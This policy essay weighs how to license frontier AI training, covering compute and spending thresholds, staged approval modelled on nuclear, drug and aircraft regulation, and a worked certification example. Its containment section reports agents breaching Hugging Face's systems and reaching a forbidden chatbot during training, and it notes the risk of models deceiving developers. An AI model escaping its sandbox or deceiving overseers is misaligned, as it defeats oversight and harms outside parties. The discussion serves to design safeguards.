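By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently exclude. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. A licensing authority with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have had very few training runs to review.

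The numbers were expected to rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Epoch's projection give these totals for released models.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
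| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The low and high figures in the first two rows are the bounds of a 90% confidence interval. In the Epoch rows, they come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many compete.

On Epoch's median figures, developers would produce about 68 new models a year above 10²⁶ between 2027 and 2030, or more than one a week. A committee that met every other month, as the HFEA's does, would have to decide roughly eleven applications at each meeting. These figures are underestimates, because Epoch does not count post-trained variants separately and cannot count models that companies keep secret. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the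 European threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

A legislature could hold the number of runs that need a licence steady by defining the threshold relative to the frontier, for instance as a tenth of the largest run to date. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models would meet that test in 2030. But developers would need to know the size of their competitors' runs, which most developers keep secret. A model that needed a licence one year also might not need one two years later, even though it was just as dangerous.

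### Cost

As compute became cheaper, more and more ordinary models would have crossed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 1047. Legislators therefore amended the bill so that a model also had to cost more than $100 million in training compute to be covered. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A cost test is good at sparing small companies and is easy to understand. It is worse than a compute test at tracking a given danger, because the cost of reaching a capability falls both as training needs less compute and as compute gets cheaper. If the compute required fell threefold each year and the price of each operation fell by 30%, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $23 million in a year and $5 million in two.

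Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its leading models in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, so it would have fallen below the cost threshold in SB 1047. Prices differ between a developer that owns its chips and one that rents them, so a statute would need a standard price to stop companies from choosing whichever figure suits them.

### Measured capability

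Licensing models by capability seems natural if the worry is about what they can do. Altman's 2023 proposal took this approach, and the EU's AI Act formally relies on "high-impact capabilities", using compute only to presume that a model has them.

But a developer has no model to test before the first run, so it cannot use a trigger of this kind to determine whether it needs permission to begin. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a perverse incentive not to look for one.

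Developers can partly predict a model's performance from the size of its training run. Caputo explains that a model's error in predicting text falls quite reliably as compute and data increase, and that lower error roughly corresponds to more useful abilities. Models still sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted. These predictions are good enough to decide who should answer a regulator's questions, but a court could hardly convict someone because a prediction turned out to be wrong.

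Capability tests make more sense later on. A regulator could require a developer to stop and seek further permission if a model reached a specified score during training. The developer would already be regulated by then, so the law could order it to run the tests, which would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing. Caputo expects the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear basis for deciding where to direct their limited staff.

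### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mostly on the company rather than the model. Their sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. They leave open what the law should require of covered firms, with options ranging from publishing information to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants.

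They mainly compare banks with drug companies. US law regulates drugs largely product by product, because development is slow and what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of banking law regulates the bank itself. The comparison with banks works well for a developer that runs its model on its own machines and updates it every few weeks. It is less convincing for open-weight models, which are more like drugs because the developer loses control of them on publication.

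The strongest practical argument for this trigger is that it covers work outside the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Developers find new methods through experiments, including the methods that made GPT-5 cheaper to train. A company-wide law could also cover the theft of secret methods, the vetting of staff and the use of models inside the company. A regulator would rarely have to decide whether a model was new.

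Companies might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking, employment and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a scheme would be obvious. That seems right for the current leaders, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing alone was about $9 billion in 2025.

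The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If a company can reproduce a dangerous ability without spending $1 billion a year, a law that licenses only companies spending that much will at most delay its spread. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) similarly say that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require new laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this objection, but they think a law for frontier companies would still be necessary because the newest risks would appear there first.

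Some laws and bills combine the two approaches. SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ and gives lighter duties to developers above it that have less than $500 million in revenue, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, adds tests of revenue and spending to the same compute threshold. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed company charters, which would also apply to the developer.

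### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they approve of using it to trigger notification and encourage testing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls compute most useful as an "initial" metric, because better data and model designs can raise capability without more computation.

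This is a good defence of a reporting rule. If a threshold triggers only a notice, the developer of a harmless model just fills in a form, so the regulator can set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for improvements in efficiency. If it triggers a licence requirement, that developer may wait for months, so the regulator will face strong pressure to set the threshold high, where it leaves out efficient models like GPT-5.

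A statute could separate notification from licensing. A developer planning a run above, for example, 10²⁵ FLOP would notify the regulator and describe its methods, its expected results and any larger model from which it would distil. The regulator would then have a short fixed period in which to require a full licence application, and if it did not, the run could go ahead. The developer would know before it started whether it needed a licence, which is necessary if training without one is a crime, and the regulator could consider factors that a FLOP count leaves out. The weakness is that the regulator would often have to judge a plan within days.

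### Licensing a run, a model, a company or a data centre

Choosing what triggers the need for a licence leaves open what the licence should cover. A law could require any company that carries out one large training run to hold a licence for everything it does.

| Subject of the licence | What it would cover well | What it would largely leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Theft or escape during a large run, before any release | Experiments, and heavy computation after training |
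| Model | Testing, release and later changes to one system | Dangers from several models working together; security of secret methods |
| Company | Experiments, staff, security and internal deployment | Capable developers below the size threshold |
| Data centre | All large-scale computing in one building, including the use of models | Work spread over several sites; smaller machines |

Of these, a data centre is the most like an embryology laboratory, because inspectors can find it and count the machines inside. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a separate threshold for data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a data centre of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days. The cluster in the earlier example sustained 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If that was 40% of its theoretical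 capacity, the cluster was a fifth of the size covered by the order, yet it could complete the same run in about five months. If licensing used the order's threshold, a developer willing to wait could therefore train a very large model in a data centre that didn't need a licence.

The main licence should probably apply to the company, because so much of the risk now comes from experiments, post-training and internal use. The law could then require separate consent for the company's largest runs, as measured by compute. A regulator would review each company thoroughly every few years and need to study only a few runs closely.

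Smaller developers would need a different rule, such as the 2023 order's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Epoch knew of at least 324 models of all kinds that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so licensing every training run above that level would be unmanageable. A low threshold is practical only where the legislature can name the dangerous field in advance, and it would not cover a general-purpose model trained with little compute that had learned the same biology from ordinary text.

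## Approval in stages for nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft

Regulators of nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft normally approve large projects in stages. The applicant needs a further permission at each stage, when more evidence is available. The HFEA did this on a small scale when it held back the Crick Institute's gene editing until the regulator received proof of ethics approval.

### Nuclear plants: permission to build, load fuel and operate

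The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a nuclear plant in two ways, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Under the older process, a company needs a construction permit to build the plant and a separate licence to operate it, so it may spend billions of dollars on a plant that the NRC won't let it run. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which permits construction and, on conditions, operation.

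A combined licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the finished plant must undergo and the criteria for passing them. The NRC must find that the plant meets every criterion before operation may begin, as the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* explains. Between 210 and 285 days before planned fuel loading, the NRC also gives the public a narrow opportunity to request a hearing on whether the plant meets them. Because both sides know the tests before construction starts, they have less to argue about at the end. POWER Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation* describes this check at a new reactor in Georgia in 2022, when all 92 reactors in commercial operation in the United States had used the older route.

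Britain relies more openly on hold points. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, including conditions on construction, design changes and commissioning. According to ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024), the first major hold point is usually the pouring of the first concrete for the nuclear island, the part of the plant that contains the reactor. ONR lets work continue after assessing a safety report for that site. The trade site Current reported that the site licence for Sizewell C, a plant planned for the Suffolk coast, did not itself permit nuclear construction. The company needed ONR's permission for that and for later stages of construction and commissioning.

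ONR can also stop work between the planned hold points, which lets it deal with unforeseen risks. Under licence condition 19(5), a company told to halt construction may not restart without ONR's consent.

Nuclear construction has one especially good place for a hold point, just before the operator loads fuel and starts a chain reaction. Until then a mistake mostly costs money, but afterwards it can release radiation.

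### What one reactor application cost

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a small reactor to be built largely in a factory. On 31 December 2016 it applied to the NRC for a design certification, which approves a standard design so that later builders can use it without another review of its safety. The NRC accepted the application for review the following March. Its staff finished their safety review in August 2020, which met the 42-month schedule, according to the NRC (2020). But a certification takes the form of a regulation, and the NRC issued this one only in January 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, just over six years after NuScale applied.

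NuScale's application ran to 12,000 pages, and the regulator could audit more than 2 million further pages, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour compiling the information, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*.

Fees for the review probably made up a small part of that. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for a design certification. At the hourly rate of $290, that comes to

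179,395 × $290 ≈ $52 million

The longest review in the NRC's figures would have cost about $75 million, or 15% of what NuScale reported spending. The rest went on designing, testing and documenting the reactor, and a careful company would have done some of that without a regulator. Lower fees would therefore do little to make applications cheaper. However, a reader commenting on the NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) reasonably objected that NuScale had refined a familiar type of reactor that the NRC already had methods to review. A company with a truly different design would have a harder time, because the NRC had no defined way to review one.

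The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) attributes much of the difficulty to an unfinished design. NuScale had not completed its piping design or the necessary tests on a new valve system for emergency cooling. When it ran those tests during the review, it had to redesign the valves, and the staff had to review them again. The staff kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues". They had proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days, but the company asked for 60 and met the 60-day target about 70% of the time.

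The NRC was reviewing its own performance, so it had a reason to blame the applicant, but it also criticised itself. It had divided the work among specialist branches, whose reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. NuScale mainly complained that it could not formally appeal against the staff's early interpretations of the rules. Demands therefore grew from one applicant to the next, whether or not they made reactors safer. The NRC replied that applicants could already take disagreements to senior managers or the commissioners. This protects applicants less than the HFEA's appeals committee does.

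The review also dealt with real hazards. Boron in the cooling water restrains the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. If the emergency cooling system operated, the boron could become unevenly distributed and the reaction might restart. NuScale changed the design during the review to address such problems, which was much cheaper than changing a finished plant.

Nobody has built NuScale's certified design. The company moved on to a more powerful version, which needed its own approval. In 2023, NuScale and its customers in Utah cancelled their planned plant because of rising costs. The NRC accepted the new application in July 2023, seven months after NuScale had finished submitting it, and approved the design in May 2025, two months early. The second review was much faster, probably because NuScale and the NRC had learned from the first. But design approval is useful only if the design stays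 the same for longer than the review takes.

### The effort to shorten nuclear reviews

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) went further, directing the NRC to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by capping the fees it could collect.

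The order's case against the NRC is that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. This does not prove that licensing was the obstacle, because by 2022 the NRC had completed reviews of combined-licence applications for 14 new reactors, and at least twelve of those produced no electricity. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped most of them. Critics of the NRC can fairly reply that slow reviews add to those costs, because investors wait longer for a return.

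Most of the resulting changes to the rules came in 2026:

- In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described by Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
- A separate July proposal would limit environmental reviews mainly to radiation and security, with deadlines and page limits, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026).
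- A final rule in October made it easier for applicants to rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the energy and defence departments (NRC).
- A final rule in November set deadlines for contested hearings. The most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Opponents of the October rule feared that it would weaken independent review. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and hold applicants to the same requirements. That answers the objection, but not the concern about staffing. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports unusually high departures from the NRC and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". If the reviewers can't finish by the deadline,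 the NRC will have to refuse a design that may be safe or approve one it has not fully examined.

The order also made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that a duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise a safety regulator's work without much public benefit. Its evidence comes from the regulation of medicines and finance in Britain, so it is only suggestive for American reactors.

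### Medicines: thirty days to object to a trial, but no sale without approval

In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people if the regulator, the FDA, does not object within thirty days of receiving its application. The application includes laboratory and animal results, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. If the FDA objects, it issues a clinical hold, and the trial cannot start until the company has dealt with the objection. Two FDA scientists, Lapteva and Pariser, found that the agency put about 9% of the applications it received in 2013 on hold. But the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

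New drugs could once also go on sale in the United States without the FDA's explicit approval. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the drug could go on sale if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days.

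The weakness of approval by default became clear after a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the review period each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Americans escaped a much larger disaster only because Kelsey persisted. In 1962 Congress ended approval by default, gave the FDA 180 days to review an application, and required evidence from trials that a drug worked.

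The thirty-day default is safer for trials because the first trials involve few people and the FDA can stop a trial at any time. The table shows the usual stages. Its last column comes from a 2021 study by BIO, a biotechnology trade association, covering 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Usual number of people | Main question | Share of drugs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
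| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does the drug seem to work? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Do the benefits hold up in a larger group, and what are the side effects? | 58% |
| FDA decision on sale | No new trial | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the shares gives the chance that a drug entering human trials will reach the market:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

About 92 in every 100 drugs fail, nearly all before the FDA makes its final decision. Companies abandon some for commercial reasons. Companies also seldom pay for an application they expect to fail, so the high approval rate at the final stage does not mean that the FDA is lenient.

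In a 2014 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half of them on first submission and 74% eventually. Among drugs that won approval later, the median delay after the first refusal was 435 days. The FDA now aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months after a 60-day initial check, or six months if the drug has priority.

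Drug approval depends on agreed tests and on harms that doctors can count. The company and the FDA usually discuss in advance what a phase 3 trial will measure, such as deaths or heart attacks. Sacks and colleagues found that some applications failed because the company had measured something that did not reflect a real benefit to patients.

Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If none of *n* participants suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about

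3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. A trial in which 3,000 people take the drug therefore cannot rule out a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000. If a million patients later took the drug, that would mean 1,000 injuries. Regulators therefore have to watch for harm after approval. Davies and Smakman found that some sectors do this poorly, and suggest that more money for the work would help.

The classic criticism of the FDA is that it keeps useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. Defenders of the law reply that the number had begun to fall before 1962, that it fell in other countries too, and that Congress meant the law to keep ineffective drugs off the market. Both sides have a point. The public rarely notices patients who die because a good drug arrived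 too late, though it does see the victims of a bad one.

Faster decisions also carry risks. The FDA has reviewed drugs under deadlines since the 1990s. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. If their finding is correct, the NRC's new 18-month limit could lead to similarly rushed reviews.

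Approval also seems to have favoured large companies. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies, while the largest gained because their competitors weakened. Small biotechnology companies have since become a major source of new drugs, so approval has not closed the industry to newcomers. It may help them, since investors and doctors can trust an unknown company's drug once the FDA has checked it. But small companies often need a larger partner to pay for phase 3 trials.

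### Aircraft: separate approval for the design and the factory

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its design. It also needs a production certificate, which Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe as "approval to manufacture duplicate products" of that design. Each finished aircraft then gets its own certificate of airworthiness.

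The separation between design and production approval proved useful in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Because the fault was in Boeing's manufacturing, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month but left the design certificate in place. The HFEA lacks this kind of intermediate penalty.

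To obtain a type certificate, an aircraft maker first agrees with the FAA on a certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. They then plan a test or analysis for each requirement, and the maker must show that the design passes them all. Salvador proposes a similar sequence for AI models.

Many of the requirements concern the probability of failure. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could cause a crash with many deaths must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A "major" failure, which adds significantly to the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to 10⁻⁵. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, the expected number of failures is

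10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01 a year, or one in a century

10⁷ × 10⁻⁵ = 100 a year

The maker's judgement of how serious a failure would be can therefore change the permitted failure rate ten-thousandfold, and the value of the tests, however precise, depends on that judgement.

### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some of the aircraft maker's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of the design comply. The company still pays them while they do this work.

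Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation officials, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had greatly expanded MCAS's functions during development. The FAA had received fragmented information about the changes and never assessed the complete system. The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had known the details. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

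A committee of the US House of Representatives published a harsher report in September 2020. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists on other safety questions, so more checking by government staff alone would not have been enough.

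Defenders of delegation say the regulator could not manage without it. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that ending it would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should keep delegation. Congress kept it, but a December 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and prohibited interference with employees doing delegated work.

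That compromise seems right for routine parts that engineers understand well. It is much riskier for new technology, because the regulator cannot sensibly decide which checks to delegate until its own staff understand what is new. MCAS was new to the 737, and the FAA delegated much of the checking without that understanding.

### How far the aviation record supports approval

Advocates of approval often point to aviation's safety record. Salvador noted in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in two crashes of the 737 MAX, a design the FAA had certified, because both crashes happened abroad. In January 2025 a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 more people. Flying is still very safe, but much of that safety comes from pilot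 training, air traffic control and accident investigation, so the record is better evidence for the whole system than for design approval alone.

Airbus and Boeing make nearly all the world's large airliners. Certification probably contributes to this, and critics could count that against it, but the many billions of dollars needed to develop a new airliner would keep most companies out anyway.

Certification has a clearer effect on what existing companies build. A maker can amend an old type certificate instead of applying for a new one, and then has to prove much less. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. One advantage was that pilots and engineers had decades of experience with the 737. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed its handling. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like older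 737s and pilots could switch to it without expensive simulator training.

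## What a developer would have to show before, during and after training

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft designs to AI, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration as the regulator. It describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one application through it.

Suppose an American company called Calder wants to train a successor to a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP. The new model will have 1 trillion active parameters and train on 50 trillion tokens. Calder also plans 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

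6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training

3 × 10²⁶ + 10²⁶ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total

The run would last about 93 days, including 69 of pre-training, on 100,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run exceeds the scheme's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Calder has to go through all five phases.

| Phase | What Calder does | What the regulator needs before the next phase |
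|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses its plans informally with the regulator | A report of how much computation Calder intends to use |
| Before training | Applies for permission to train | An application good enough to earn a training authorisation |
| Training | Trains under supervision while both sides agree the later tests | A list of requirements, a test plan and the finished model |
| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Enough evidence to issue a card stating where and how Calder may use the model |
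| After deployment | Repeats tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors | No further phase, but the regulator can fine Calder or withdraw approval |

### Predictions from smaller runs

The informal consultation takes little effort and gives both sides time to devise tests for anything unusual in the design. For a project of this size, the regulator would then appoint a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning specialists to decide whether Calder may pass each later gate.

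In its application, Calder describes the model and its data, sets out a timetable for each kind of training, and explains its safety and security measures. It also has to predict how the model will score on specified tests at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters, with a margin of error for each prediction. Calder pays for unnecessary precautions if it overestimates the model's ability, and the board may halt the run if the model does better than predicted. This gives Calder good incentives to predict accurately, provided that accurate predictions are possible.

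Calder can predict one thing well. Developers train a series of small models and fit a curve to their results, often of the form

L = E + A ÷ Cᵇ

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and C is the computation used. The developer estimates the constants E, A and b from the small runs. In this invented example, E is 1.60 and the rest of the loss falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computation.

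| Run | FLOP | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10²³ | 2.10 | 8.2 |
| Small | 10²⁴ | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| Small | 10²⁵ | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| Planned pre-training run (predicted) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.83 | 6.2 |

Perplexity, eᴸ, is another form of the same measurement. A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens.

A fall in perplexity from 6.8 to 6.2 tells the regulator very little about whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers. Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, all of which have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a twenty-step task with probability

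p²⁰

A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 1% of such tasks. That share rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. Someone who tried the 80% model fifty times would more likely than not see no success, and might report that it lacked the ability. Modest, steady improvement in each step would then look like a sudden jump.

Some surprises are therefore failures of measurement, which Calder could avoid by scoring each step separately. But its testers could do this only for tasks they had thought to test. Anderljung and colleagues treat unexpected capabilities as one of the three basic problems in regulating frontier models.

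OpenAI nevertheless wants to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set thresholds for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared safety standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Those gains come from reinforcement learning, for which Calder plans to use a quarter of its computation. Perplexity is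 therefore easiest to predict for the part of the run that probably matters less.

A smaller version of the same model would be better evidence if it went through every kind of training and was fully tested. *AI Regulation*, Avin's flow chart for national rules, has the developer start with a "minimal viable model", send it to outside evaluators, and stop if it behaves in unexpectedly risky ways. The developer then trains larger models in steps, with more outside tests at each one. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. It said it had held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

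The regulator could also limit how far each new model goes beyond the last. Anderljung and colleagues suggest avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. Calder wants to use four times as much computation as it did for its previous model, so the board might require a full set of tests at twice as much. Small steps would still not guarantee safety. Avin lists dangers that his chart does not address, including a model that begins to deceive its developers without warning between one size and the next.

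### Security and containment

Calder can offer firmer evidence about security, because its buildings, staff and networks already exist. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator certify data centres by the strength of attacker they can resist. A data centre that could stop only a moderate attack would not be allowed to hold a model that a foreign intelligence service might try to steal. The regulator could complete this certification long before Calder applied for a licence.

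Containment means keeping the model from reaching anything outside its test environment, or sandbox. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends sandboxes for any experiment that might bring out dangerous behaviour. Events in 2026 showed that containment depends heavily on the quality of the sandbox.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. During the testing, an unreleased model got into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. On 20 September,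 an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. InfoCom lists this among the incidents behind OpenAI's later, wider pause in training. This was much less serious than breaking into a company, but it happened about a month after OpenAI had described its improvements.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI now runs models inside sandboxes and virtual machines on networks cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. An attack by a capable opponent is probably the best test of containment. But the account comes from the developer, and before a run begins the strongest available attacker is the previous model, not the one the sandbox will have to hold. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the second problem by recommending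 attacks with checkpoints from the run in progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A regulator should require Calder to run the same kind of attacks and let outsiders take part.

### The argument for permission before training

A licence required only for release would not have covered the July or September incidents. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test. A developer's private research can now harm people who have not agreed to the risk, which is the usual reason for requiring permission in advance.

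*Certified Safe* suggests that a new regime might begin by requiring approval before sale, and add a requirement for permission to train later, as models become more attractive to thieves. The 2026 incidents are a reason to require permission to train that is unrelated to theft. OpenAI already partly accepts that models can need controls before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's policy for complying with Californian and European law, mainly covers models it has deployed externally, along with some risks from internal use.

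The danger rises when the developer first lets the model act, whether to test it or to train it by reinforcement learning. The incidents do not show that the first training run is dangerous in itself, and a model that only predicts text, with no tools, cannot attack anyone's computers. Calder should face its most demanding hold point just before it first lets the model act, because that step is the nearest thing in AI to loading fuel into a reactor.

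There are still good reasons to require permission at the start. Pre-training creates parameters that someone could steal. It is also expensive, and at $2 an hour for each chip, Calder's 69 days would cost about $330 million. A regulator that first looked at the project after that money had been spent would find it hard to refuse permission or ask for a differently designed data centre.

Opponents can point out that OpenAI slowed down, and later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without any law requiring it to. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, and according to InfoCom, it complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A common legal requirement would reduce that disadvantage, though only among companies the law could reach.

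### Checkpoints during the run

Once Calder has its authorisation, it tests each checkpoint and compares the results with its predictions. If a result falls outside the agreed range, Calder has to revise its later forecasts and may also have to strengthen its security. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the world's best after only a third of its training. The board could then stop the run.

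The spacing of these tests matters. OpenAI's first safety framework called for them at least every time effective computation doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective computation is a measure that allows for better training methods. Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, defends close spacing. It cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in their instructions emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, so the risks might change within a threefold increase or less.

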